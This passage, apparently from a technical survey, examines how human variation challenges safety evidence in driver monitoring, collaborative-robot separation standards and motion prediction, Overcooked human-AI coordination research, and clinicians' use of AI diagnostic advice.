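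Drowsiness is also hard to test, because the test driver only pretends to be sleepy. Closing one's eyes on cue is easy to repeat, but Grover and Avery point out that a system that responds to it may be less sensitive to the gradual decline of a driver who is really tired. Some systems report drowsiness only after a long stretch of monotonous driving, and these proved very hard to test consistently. Palao and colleagues conclude that developers should use drivers who are really drowsy. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies on the dossier and reserves the right to investigate.

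Laboratories also drive each car on public roads, where the test driver notes every irrelevant alert, such as a distraction warning while looking at the road or a drowsiness warning while feeling wide awake. Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points if the problem is serious. The road drive is the part of the scheme most likely to reveal false alarms in normal use, but its result depends on the driver's face. A laboratory could learn much more by repeating the drive with several people from the ends of the range, including one whose eyes open to only 6 millimetres.

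## Robots that predict a co-worker's movements

Most industrial robots work behind fences, which protect everybody equally. A *collaborative robot* shares its space with people, for example by handing parts to someone assembling a gearbox, and it has to slow down or stop before it hurts them. How much distance it must keep depends on what the person does next. Designers can handle differences between workers by assuming a limit that nobody should exceed, such as a top walking speed, or by training a component to predict where a particular worker will move.

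Standards rely on the assumed limit. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that it has been fully absorbed into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for companies that install robots in workplaces. The formula for the distance between person and robot has moved from a supplementary document to a binding annex.

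### A limit on how fast anyone moves

The formula is part of a method called *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, note that external sensing systems do the monitoring, rather than the robot itself. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a smoother version, in which the robot's speed falls steadily as the person crosses the yellow zone and reaches zero at the edge of the red zone.

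The red zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the minimum distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before being detected, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. S_h equals v_h × (T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r is the reaction time and T_s is the stopping time. Few systems measure v_h, so most use a default of 1.6 metres per second (5.8 km/h).

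If a robot needs 0.5 seconds to react and stop, S_h is 0.8 metres. A person running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. If the other terms are ignored, the runner would reach the robot after 0.27 seconds, while the robot is still moving.

The shortfall is the person's excess speed multiplied by the total stopping time, so a robot that stops faster depends less on the assumption about people's speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds, stops in another 100, and needs a separation of 0.236 metres before the allowances for the sensor. With the same runner, it would need 0.382 metres, a shortfall of 15 centimetres instead of 70. By contrast, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid robot's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and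 where it is in its stride, and it may be walking towards the person.

The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a general standard on where to place safeguards around machines. The standard also assumes 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. The summary of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) calls these speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience" but cites no study. Both that edition and the current one, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), exclude running, jumping and falling.

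Long experience is evidence that the figure is not badly wrong for ordinary factory work, but it does not show how many workers exceed it or how often. The figure is a brisk walking pace, and many adults can walk faster when they are late for a shift. An employer could count how often this happens by recording approaches to the robot for a few weeks. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes a similar method, which tracks where people stand, maps the places they occupy most and suggests new zones that may save floor space or time. But a map based on current operators may not fit a new operator who stands on the other side of the bench.

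### Contact that should not injure

ISO/TS 15066 also allows robots to touch people if the contact stays below certain limits, which is called *power and force limiting*. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the rules distinguish clamping, where the person cannot pull the body part away, from a brief impact, after which the body part can recoil. The 2025 standard keeps the 2016 table of limits for 29 body regions. The table is in an annex that is formally only informative, but the binding text refers to it and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures.

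Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* describes the limits as a way to avoid pain or discomfort. According to ISO/TS 15066, the pressure limits come from a single study at the University of Mainz in Germany. The researchers pressed a small metal surface against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The specification sets the limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the recorded values. The force limits come from a review of 188 sources, conducted to find the threshold of minor injuries such as bruises.

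The 75th percentile is a high choice if the aim is to avoid pain. About three-quarters of the recorded thresholds lay at or below it, so most participants would have felt the onset of pain at the permitted pressure. That may be acceptable for a rare accident, since the onset of pain is well short of an injury. A bigger concern is that the sample of healthy adults does not represent workers who take blood thinners and bruise easily, or who have fragile bones.

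Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that the force, duration and location of a contact also vary greatly from person to person. A movement at shoulder height for one worker may be at head height for another. They suggest that a robot may need a calibration phase with each operator before work begins. This would help regular operators, but not a visitor or cleaner who has not gone through it.

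### Where a learned prediction goes wrong

A robot that assumes the worst about everybody's movements slows down for a worker who is only walking past, and it needs more floor space than it uses. A *motion predictor* can reduce these problems by estimating where the worker is going. It is usually a neural network that takes a person's recent body positions and outputs their likely positions over the next few moments. Developers train it on recordings of people at work.

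The network learns the routes and gestures in those recordings. Suppose everyone in them walked straight from the bench to the parts shelf. If a worker steps around a pallet, or reaches across with the left hand because the right is sore, the network may still predict a movement close to the straight route. If the planner treats this prediction as reliable, it may move the robot's arm into space the worker is about to enter.

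More varied recordings would help, but few exist. *PrediFlow* (2025) predicts how a person will move while taking products apart with a robot, and accounts for the effect of the robot's motion on the person. Its developers trained it on a single data set of their own because no large manufacturing data set contains enough interaction. The predictions do not yet influence what the robot does.

### Widening the prediction after a surprise

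Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, accept that any model will fit some people and situations badly. Their system therefore measures how well the model fits while the robot is moving. It assumes that the person is trying to reach a goal, and gives every possible action u from position x a value Q(x, u). In their main example, the value is the length of the shortest path to the goal that begins with that step, with a minus sign in front. The probability of an action is then

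P(u | x; β) = e^(βQ(x,u)) / Σ e^(βQ(x,u′)),

where the sum covers all the actions available. Higher values make an action more likely, and β determines how much more. Earlier researchers interpreted β as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as confidence in the model. If β is zero, every action is equally likely. If it is large, nearly all the probability goes to the best action.

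The example below assumes that a person is 5 metres from the goal and can step 1 metre in any of four directions. The two values of β are those Fisac and colleagues used for comparison in their experiments.

| Next step | High confidence (β = 10) | Low confidence (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 99.997% | 26% |
| To the left | 0.002% | 25% |
| To the right | 0.002% | 25% |
| Away from the goal | Almost zero | 24% |

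After each step, the system updates its belief about β with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each value's previous probability by the probability of the observed step under that value, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the two values start out equally likely, the high value has a probability of 98% after three steps towards the goal. If the fourth step is to the side, this drops to 0.1%. One surprising step therefore removes the confidence built up over several ordinary ones. The prediction then spreads out in all directions, and the robot has to leave more room. The real system does the same with about ten values of β.

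This partly answers the objection by Kress-Gazit and colleagues that nobody can list all the ways people vary, because the system can become more cautious without identifying why a person left the expected route.

The planner rejects any point on the robot's path where the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It checks each moment separately, so the limit does not apply to the path as a whole. Ten moments with a probability of 0.9% each would all pass, although the combined risk could be close to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, but argue that the risk is smaller in practice because the robot keeps replanning as it observes the person.

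The belief about β also drifts back towards uniform over time, so old observations count less. This suits someone who deviates once, but if a worker always walks the long way around the bench, the robot would mispredict their path on every trip. That worker would be safe but would always have a slower robot, which could matter if the employer compares output. The method can also update the model itself, for example by keeping a running average of the person's walking speed or choosing among several known goals. A system could learn a new goal for this worker, but Fisac and colleagues did not test that.

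### What the walking experiments tested

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, then simulated a small drone flying to its own destination as each recording played. They compared the adaptive method with the two fixed levels of confidence, measuring how close the drone came to the person and how long its flight took.

In the first setting, the person walked straight to a goal the system knew, and the drone did about equally well with adaptive confidence and with either fixed level. In the second, the person had to walk around spilled coffee the system did not know about. With adaptive confidence, the drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than with either fixed level. Fixed low confidence didn't keep the drone further away. In the third, the person visited two known goals and then an unknown one. The drone kept similar distances with all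 three methods but was several seconds faster with adaptive confidence.

These results show that the adaptive method can make a robot both safer and faster when the model is missing something, but they are weak evidence for factory work. The drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and the people walked at about 1 metre per second in an area under 4 metres wide, where a motion-capture system located them roughly 235 times a second. A hand reaching to catch a falling screw moves much faster. Because the method can respond only after it has observed an unexpected movement, a robot arm half a metre away may have no time to stop.

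The method also assumes a single person who doesn't react to the robot. The simulations replayed recordings, which cannot react, so they could not test this assumption. At a shared bench, people step back, wait for the arm to pass or reach in quickly before it returns.

### Guarantees for people outside the training data

Recent work tries to use *conformal prediction* to attach a guarantee to a learned prediction. The developer keeps some recordings out of training, runs the finished predictor on them, and divides each error by the predictor's uncertainty estimate. The developer then finds the value that 95% of these ratios don't exceed. Multiplying each future uncertainty estimate by this value gives the size of a region around the predicted position. The region contains the true position at least 95% of the time, even if the predictor is poor, because a poor predictor gets larger regions.

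The guarantee requires the new data to be *exchangeable* with the held-out recordings, which roughly means that both come from the same mix of people and behaviour. A new worker can break this condition. Even if it holds, the 95% is an average, so all the misses could fall on one worker in twenty.

Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, combine such regions with a score for how unusual a movement is compared with the training data. On Human3.6M, a widely used set of recordings of human movement, the 10% of cases with the highest scores had 1.79 times the average error, so the score helps to identify movements that the network predicts badly. They give no formal guarantee for the score, and warn that it depends on what the network has learned to represent.

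Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, aim for a much stricter 99.99%. Their system uses two seconds of camera images to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds. The robot moves only if it can stop completely without touching the predicted regions. They compared these regions with ones based on the ISO 13855 limit of 2 metres per second in any direction. The last column of the table is an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, which must be below one in a million per hour to meet their target safety level.

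| Method | Joint positions outside the region, per million | Median size of region | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 speed limit | 5 | 0.686 m³ | 0.16 |
| Learned, calibrated for each joint and moment | 160 | 0.090 m³ | 0.95 |
| Learned, calibrated for the whole movement at once | 1 | 0.413 m³ | 0.019 |
| Learned, not calibrated | 6,800 | 0.011 m³ | 16,100 |

The main version reduced the median region to less than a seventh of the size. It barely met the required rate, although it missed 160 positions per million against a target of 100. Without calibration, the network would have been far too dangerous.

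Thumm and colleagues trained the network on five people, calibrated it on a sixth and tested it on a seventh. This properly tests the network on an unseen person, but only one. Even if a system works for one randomly chosen person, it could still fail for up to 95% of the population, at 95% confidence. The researchers report their failure rate with 99.999% confidence. They replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, but the confidence figure still covers only this one person's movements.

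The researchers also removed all movements faster than 2 metres per second from the tests, because the ISO model is not meant to cover them. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the fast reaches on which both methods are most likely to fail. The researchers describe the result as necessary but not sufficient for certification, and call for tests on a larger and more diverse set of movements.

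Their system has a monitor for unusual inputs, but filtering out the inputs it flagged removed only 2 of the 436 prediction failures. When the monitor flags an input, the system reuses its previous prediction. This reduces interruptions by 24%, but the coverage guarantee does not extend to reused predictions. Fisac and colleagues' method would widen the prediction instead, which is safer when the cause is an unfamiliar person rather than a bad camera image.

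A test that leaves out several people in turn gives better evidence about variation. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026) trained nine versions of a model for predicting movement during daily tasks, each without a different participant, and tested each version on the person left out. The median error rose only from 0.61 to 0.64 metres overall, but from 0.67 to 0.76 metres when people were slowing down. This is encouraging for the typical newcomer. But the median would hardly change if the model failed badly for one of the nine people, so a safety case would need the error for each person separately.

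Leaving people out does not account for how people react to the robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a new robot plan changes how people move, which breaks a guarantee calibrated on old recordings. It proposes simulating how people would respond to each plan and recalculating the regions. The guarantee then depends on how realistic the simulated people are. The same difficulty arises when developers train game-playing agents with varied simulated partners.

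For now, the safest way to use a motion predictor is alongside the separation rule. The robot can use predictions to choose a path that keeps out of the worker's way or to slow down earlier, but not to come closer than the rule allows. A wrong prediction then wastes time but does not remove the rule's protection. This arrangement loses the space savings that Thumm and colleagues demonstrated, and it still does not protect a person who runs.

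### Robots that learn from a co-worker

Engineers can at least analyse a robot's own movements in advance, unless workers teach it new tasks. In *learning from demonstration*, a worker performs a task and the robot works out its own way of achieving the same result. Eder and colleagues observe that this conflicts with ISO/TS 15066, under which the hardware, software and task should be in their final form before anyone assesses the hazards. They wrote in 2014, when the specification was still a draft.

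A safe demonstration does not guarantee that the robot will perform the task safely. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because the two had different hands and grips. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a robot tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties, adds a further danger because the robot has to try some bad actions to learn from them, and the teacher may be standing beside it.

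Eder and colleagues propose including safety requirements as constraints when the robot plans a task, and doing some of the checking while the robot works. A runtime monitor would then check only the behaviour the robot is carrying out, not everything it might ever learn. Their position paper reports no test of a robot that works this way.

Teaching also makes the robot's behaviour depend on who taught it. A tall, left-handed worker may teach it to hand over parts at a height and on a side that suit them. A shorter colleague may then have to lean across the robot's path to take each part. A monitor could stop the arm before it hits them, but the colleague would still have to lean in for every part until somebody retaught the task.

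## Game-playing agents paired with unfamiliar human partners

A machine that shares a task with a person has to predict where that person will move and also choose its own part in the task, and the best choice depends on what the person does. Testing such a machine with a hundred factory workers would be slow and could hurt somebody, so researchers often use a computer game instead. The most popular is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use it to study *zero-shot coordination*, in which an *agent* (here, a program that controls one of the cooks) cooperates with a partner it has never met.

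Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified version. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each serving. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or pick up, put down or use whatever is in front of them. There are five kitchens:

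| Kitchen | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to keep out of each other's way |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, since each cook is better placed for some of them |
| Coordination Ring | Which way round to walk |
| Forced Coordination | How to share the work when neither can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Whether to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round |

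The kitchen, rules and scoring stay the same whoever the partner is, so if an agent consistently scores well with one partner and badly with another, the difference comes from the partners' behaviour. Road tests seldom allow such a direct comparison, because two drivers rarely meet the same traffic.

### Why practice with copies fails with people

The usual way to train a game-playing agent is *self-play*, in which it learns by playing with copies of itself. If S(a, b) is the average score of agents a and b together, self-play trains an agent π to maximize S(π, π). This objective does not include how well π would score with any other partner.

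Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why cooperation is different. An agent that plans for a perfect opponent might expect 3 points and get 7 when the opponent makes a mistake, whereas an agent that plans for a perfect partner might expect 8 points and get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

Coordination can fail even when the partner makes no mistake. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works. A pair of copies settles on one direction by chance early in training, and further training doesn't require them to learn the other. Such an arbitrary rule is called a *convention*. Suppose a kitchen leaves three such choices open, each with two equally good options. Copies of one agent would always agree on all three, but two agents trained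 separately would do so only one time in eight.

When Carroll and colleagues paired self-play agents with people in the Coordination Ring layout, the agents would usually move in only one direction for a given part of the task, and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the agents used only the top pot, so an agent would wait for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other one.

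### Training with a model of human play

To remedy this, they gave the agent a more human partner to practise with. They recorded pairs of people recruited online and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They divided the games into two sets and trained a model on each by *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised learning with the situation as the input and the person's action as the right answer. One model became the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person during testing.

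In simulation, the self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with a human model did far better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did, but not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, with each person paired with only one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the stand-in could not do. A good team score can therefore depend on how willing and able the person is to work around the agent.

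Before training the models, the researchers discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone, so the models learned from fairly competent pairs. They also removed 41 games from the study with real partners. In some of these the person did nothing, and in many the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With these games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out is reasonable when the question is how well people and agents cooperate, but an agent sold to the public would also meet people who play this way.

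### Training with many simulated partners

A single model of human play also represents everybody as one typical player. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a large group of simulated partners instead and no recordings of people. They call their method *Fictitious Co-Play*. It works like this:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers they start from, which is enough for them to arrive at different conventions.
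2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and the finished one. These 96 versions represent partners with different levels of skill.
3. Freeze the partners so that they stop learning, and train one new agent with a partner drawn at random for each game. The new agent has to adapt to its partners because they will not adapt to it.

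The new agent thus maximises the average of S(π, πᵢ) over the 96 partners. Each partner has only about 1% of the weight, so an unusual one has little influence on training.

Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by leaving out the earlier versions. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with three types of simulated partner.

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Finished versions only | Finished versions with varied network designs |
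|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Adding unskilled and half-skilled partners to an agent's 32 expert training partners, which had different conventions, more than doubled its score with a model of human play.

In the main test, 114 people in the United States each played 20 one-minute games and earned ten cents for every dish served. On average they delivered more soups with Fictitious Co-Play agents than with self-play agents, agents that had learned together in a group of 32, or agents trained with a model of human play. They also preferred Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners, though only narrowly over those trained with the human model (p = 0.047). People delivered about as many soups with the human-model agents as with those that had learned in a group, but clearly preferred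 the human-model agents. One participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, liked partners that would accept a tomato or plate from them.

Surprisingly, an agent trained with no human data did better than one trained to play with people, but the human model in this comparison was weak because it came from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. The untrained partners may also have helped by preparing the agent for partners who rarely move, which has little to do with resembling beginners. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved, and partners like that are common among the 96 in Fictitious Co-Play but unfamiliar to a self-play agent.

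### Tests for particular partners

An average score also says little about what happens with a partner who does something unusual. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write *unit tests* to check a program's response to specific inputs. Half of their ten types of test concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup that somebody has left on a counter. The rest concern the partner:

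| What the partner does | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Blocks the dispenser that the agent needs | Take the item from a counter |
| Holds the same item as the agent and is closer to using it | Put its own item down |
| Needs to get past the agent | Move out of the way |
| Stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

The researchers wrote the tests by listing awkward situations and turning each into a concrete scene with an obvious right response. They then watched and played with trained agents to find more situations. They ran each test 50 times, with several starting positions for each situation. None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the kitchen tests, 95% on the first three partner tests and 75% on the last two, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

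When the researchers started training games from situations in recordings of human play, the agents passed more tests, but their average score with simulated partners stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the average score would have had no reason to keep this change.

Such tests are still needed alongside studies with real people, because studies often miss rare behaviour. Suppose a partner walks away from the keyboard in one game out of 500. A study of 300 games would have a 55% chance of including no such game. If it included one and the team scored nothing in that game, the average score would drop by only 0.3%. But in a million games, partners would walk away about 2,000 times.

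Like any list that experts write, the tests leave out situations that nobody thought of. Knott and colleagues also discarded situations where the right response was ambiguous. For example, if the partner is empty-handed, the agent could reasonably fetch an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to play. Differences between people matter a great deal in these situations, so a good test score doesn't show that an agent can adapt to a partner's preferences.

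### Generated partners, varied kitchens and language models

Some newer methods learn a compact description of how partners behave, instead of keeping a fixed list of partners, and use it to generate or recognise different styles. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested one such method with people in four-minute games, four to six times as long as those in many earlier studies, which gives an agent more time to adapt. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) generates partners for games in which the players cannot always see each other, and includes a study with people.

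Another approach is to train agents in many different kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent might then have to learn more general ways of cooperating, because a habit tied to the position of one pot is useless when the pot moves. Zhang and colleagues report that Kunal Jha and colleagues found support for this idea in 2025, when agents that had practised only with copies of themselves, but in many kitchens, cooperated effectively with people. However, varying the surroundings does not remove every convention. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained this way in a simpler game, where two players have to meet at one of two places, did much worse with an unfamiliar partner than with a familiar one.

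Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both. They trained six partners in randomly generated kitchens, saved versions of each from early, middle and late in training, and trained a new agent with these 18 partners in generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating what the partner will do. Seventy-three people aged 19 to 72 each played in one of two kitchens, with six types of agent in turn. The new agent had the highest average score and the best ratings for adapting to the player, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the other agents had.

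The agent predicted people's movements more accurately in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, the agent is worst at predicting beginners, who may need the most help.

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) studied teams of two people and one agent, with 30 participants. They argue that the number of possible team habits grows too fast for any set of simulated partners to cover. They therefore gave their agent an extra reward in training for moving the team towards patterns of play that had scored well before. It outperformed agents that relied on varied partners alone.

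This research uses language models both as partners and as agents. Sheng and Paleja used them to simulate partners with different personalities. This is inexpensive, but it only shows how an agent copes with a model's imitation of, for example, an impatient person. In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), language-model agents send each other requests that a person could understand without knowing any private convention, such as asking a partner to cut an ingredient. *MindAgent* (2023) used an interface that kept people's keyboard skills and GPT-4's delays from affecting their impressions of the agents. That makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it also removes some of the differences between people, as Euro NCAP does by using drilled test drivers.

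### Whether simulated partners vary as people do

Fictitious Co-Play and its successors are based on the idea that variety among simulated partners can replace variety among people. Their average scores with real partners show that the idea works as a training method. There is much weaker evidence that the simulated partners cover the ways in which people differ.

Human partners may want something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes in a kitchen that has both. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which produced mixed soups that scored no points. The agent had trained only with partners that were learning to earn the same points, so none had such a preference. Adding more partners of the same kind would probably not help. When Strouse and colleagues increased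 the number of trained partners from 4 to 32, deliveries with the model of human play rose from 8.4 to 10.6, but with 128 partners they reached only 10.8.

People also do not reliably follow the conventions that simulated partners develop. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with a set of deliberately different conventions and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, only 2,349 of 5,000 recorded situations matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. The agent still scored well, so it may have benefited more from practising in a wide range of situations than from meeting the right conventions.

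Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each training group acted in the same situation, with zero meaning they acted identically. In the two kitchens where people played, the group from their own method was the least varied. It scored 0.245 in Coordination Ring, against 0.384 to 0.456 for three rival methods, and 0.334 in Counter Circuit, against 0.366 to 0.493. Yet the agent trained with it did best with people. The varied kitchens and the prediction task may explain this, so variety among partners may still be useful, but the result shows that a developer cannot rank agents by how varied their training partners were.

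*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people. It uses a different game, in which two players land a spacecraft together, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The researchers gave their simulated partners human limits taken from research on physiology, including a delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds between seeing and acting and an inability to notice small changes in speed or tilt. They compared the simulated partners with twenty people on 22 features of play, with each person and simulated partner flying alone.

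The limited players scored 4.12 on a combined measure of difference from the people, while ordinary agents scored 7.41. Two random halves of the human group typically differed by 1.19. The limits made the agents more human on average but did not reproduce the variation between people. For example, people held down the main engine for 562 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 171 between players, while the limited players averaged 353 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 49. The 20 people came from the researchers' department and their colleagues, so a wider sample might well have varied more.

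Simmons and colleagues also paired agents with partners made by different methods. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280 points with new partners made by the same method as their training partners, but 233 with partners made by other methods. An agent can therefore come to depend on the method that generated its training partners, even if those partners look varied. Agents trained with the limited players did not show this drop, but the two types of agent scored about the same with partners unfamiliar to both. They plan a study with 100 people to find out whether any of these rankings hold for human partners.

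Until such results exist, a safety case can cite partner variety to explain how a developer trained an agent, but not to show which people the agent works with. That evidence has to come from studies with people, and those done so far are small for this purpose. About 36 of Zhang and colleagues' participants played in each kitchen. Even if the agent had cooperated well with all of them, it could still fail with up to about 8% of the population they came from, at 95% confidence. The published comparisons also use average scores. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 participants, found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, and attributed this to differences in people's experience with *Overcooked*. A safety case would therefore need the scores of the least experienced players separately.

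### What a kitchen game leaves out

All players in the game control an identical cook, which isolates their behaviour from differences in height, reach, strength, hearing and physical fatigue. Two cooks who try to enter the same square lose only a step or two, so an agent trained in the game can treat collisions as a minor delay. That would be unacceptable in a robot with a heavy arm. People may also behave differently when a mistake could hurt them. For example, a player who blocks an agent to see what happens would probably not try it with a moving machine.

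Short games also show little about how people change over months, although they can show the start of a change. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an agent tended to take over delivering dishes and leave the onions to the agent, while the team's score stayed about the same. Steady output in a factory could likewise hide that one worker has ended up doing all the lifting.

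Knott and colleagues' tests transfer to physical work more easily than the agents do. An engineer can check what a robot does when its co-worker stands still, blocks the parts bin or walks away in the middle of a handover, and can use a dummy in some of these tests. But the robot would need a much higher pass mark. The best trained agent in the kitchen game failed at least a third of its tests, and a robot that failed to get out of the way that often could not share a workbench with people.

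## Clinicians who respond differently to the same AI advice

Many medical systems only give advice. The software marks a suspicious area on an X-ray or suggests a dose, and a clinician decides what to do. Two patients with the same scan and the same advice can get different diagnoses because different doctors read the scans. An engineer can watch how a robot arm or a game-playing agent responds to each person because it acts by itself, but testing advisory software alone cannot measure differences between doctors, since the software's output is the same for both patients.

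### Three readers with the same advice

Suppose that a system gives a yes-or-no diagnosis and is wrong in 10% of cases. A clinician who rejects its advice gives the opposite answer, so the final diagnosis is wrong if the clinician accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice. If the clinician rejects a share a of the wrong advice and a share b of the right advice, the error rate is

0.10 × (1 − a) + 0.90 × b.

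| Reader (illustration) | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | All advice rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Trusting | 20% | 2% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Sceptical | 80% | 20% | 26% | 20% |

The sceptical reader catches as much wrong advice as the discerning one but makes five times as many errors, because they also reject more of the right advice, which is nine times as common as wrong advice. They err in 20% of cases whether the advice is right or wrong, as they would if they ignored it and misread a fifth of all cases. To do better than the system alone, a reader has to reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right advice. The trusting reader only just does so.

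A more accurate system would help the discerning and trusting readers but not the sceptical one. If the system were wrong in only 5% of cases and the readers behaved as before, the discerning reader's error rate would fall to 2.9% and the trusting reader's to 5.9%, which is now higher than the system's own rate. The sceptical reader's would stay at 20%.

Hospitals can easily count how often each clinician overrides the system, but this number is a poor guide to safety. The trusting reader overrides the system least but makes more than twice as many errors as the discerning reader. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to find out which advice was wrong, and that may take a biopsy or months of follow-up.

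### How 140 radiologists used the same predictions

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how much radiologists differ in their response to AI assistance. They analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture, on a scale from 0 to 100. In half of the readings, they also saw a neural network's estimates.

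The 107 radiologists recruited from companies that read scans remotely read 30 cases with the network's help and 30 different cases without it. The other 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read 60 cases both with and without it, with two weeks between sessions. The study counted the average estimate of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer, so "error" here means distance from specialist opinion.

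The network's effect on a radiologist is the number of points by which it reduced that person's average error. Across all findings, the effects ranged from a gain of 1.44 points to a loss of 1.30. Without help, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a gain of 5.6 points to a loss of 8.9. The half of the radiologists who benefited more gained 0.47 points on average and the other half lost 0.36, so the overall average alone would suggest almost no effect.

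Yu and colleagues then tested whether years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit, and found that they did not, either separately or together. Under a model combining all three, the radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points and those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09. However, the 95% confidence interval for each group was more than 0.6 points wide, so the study could have missed a modest link with experience.

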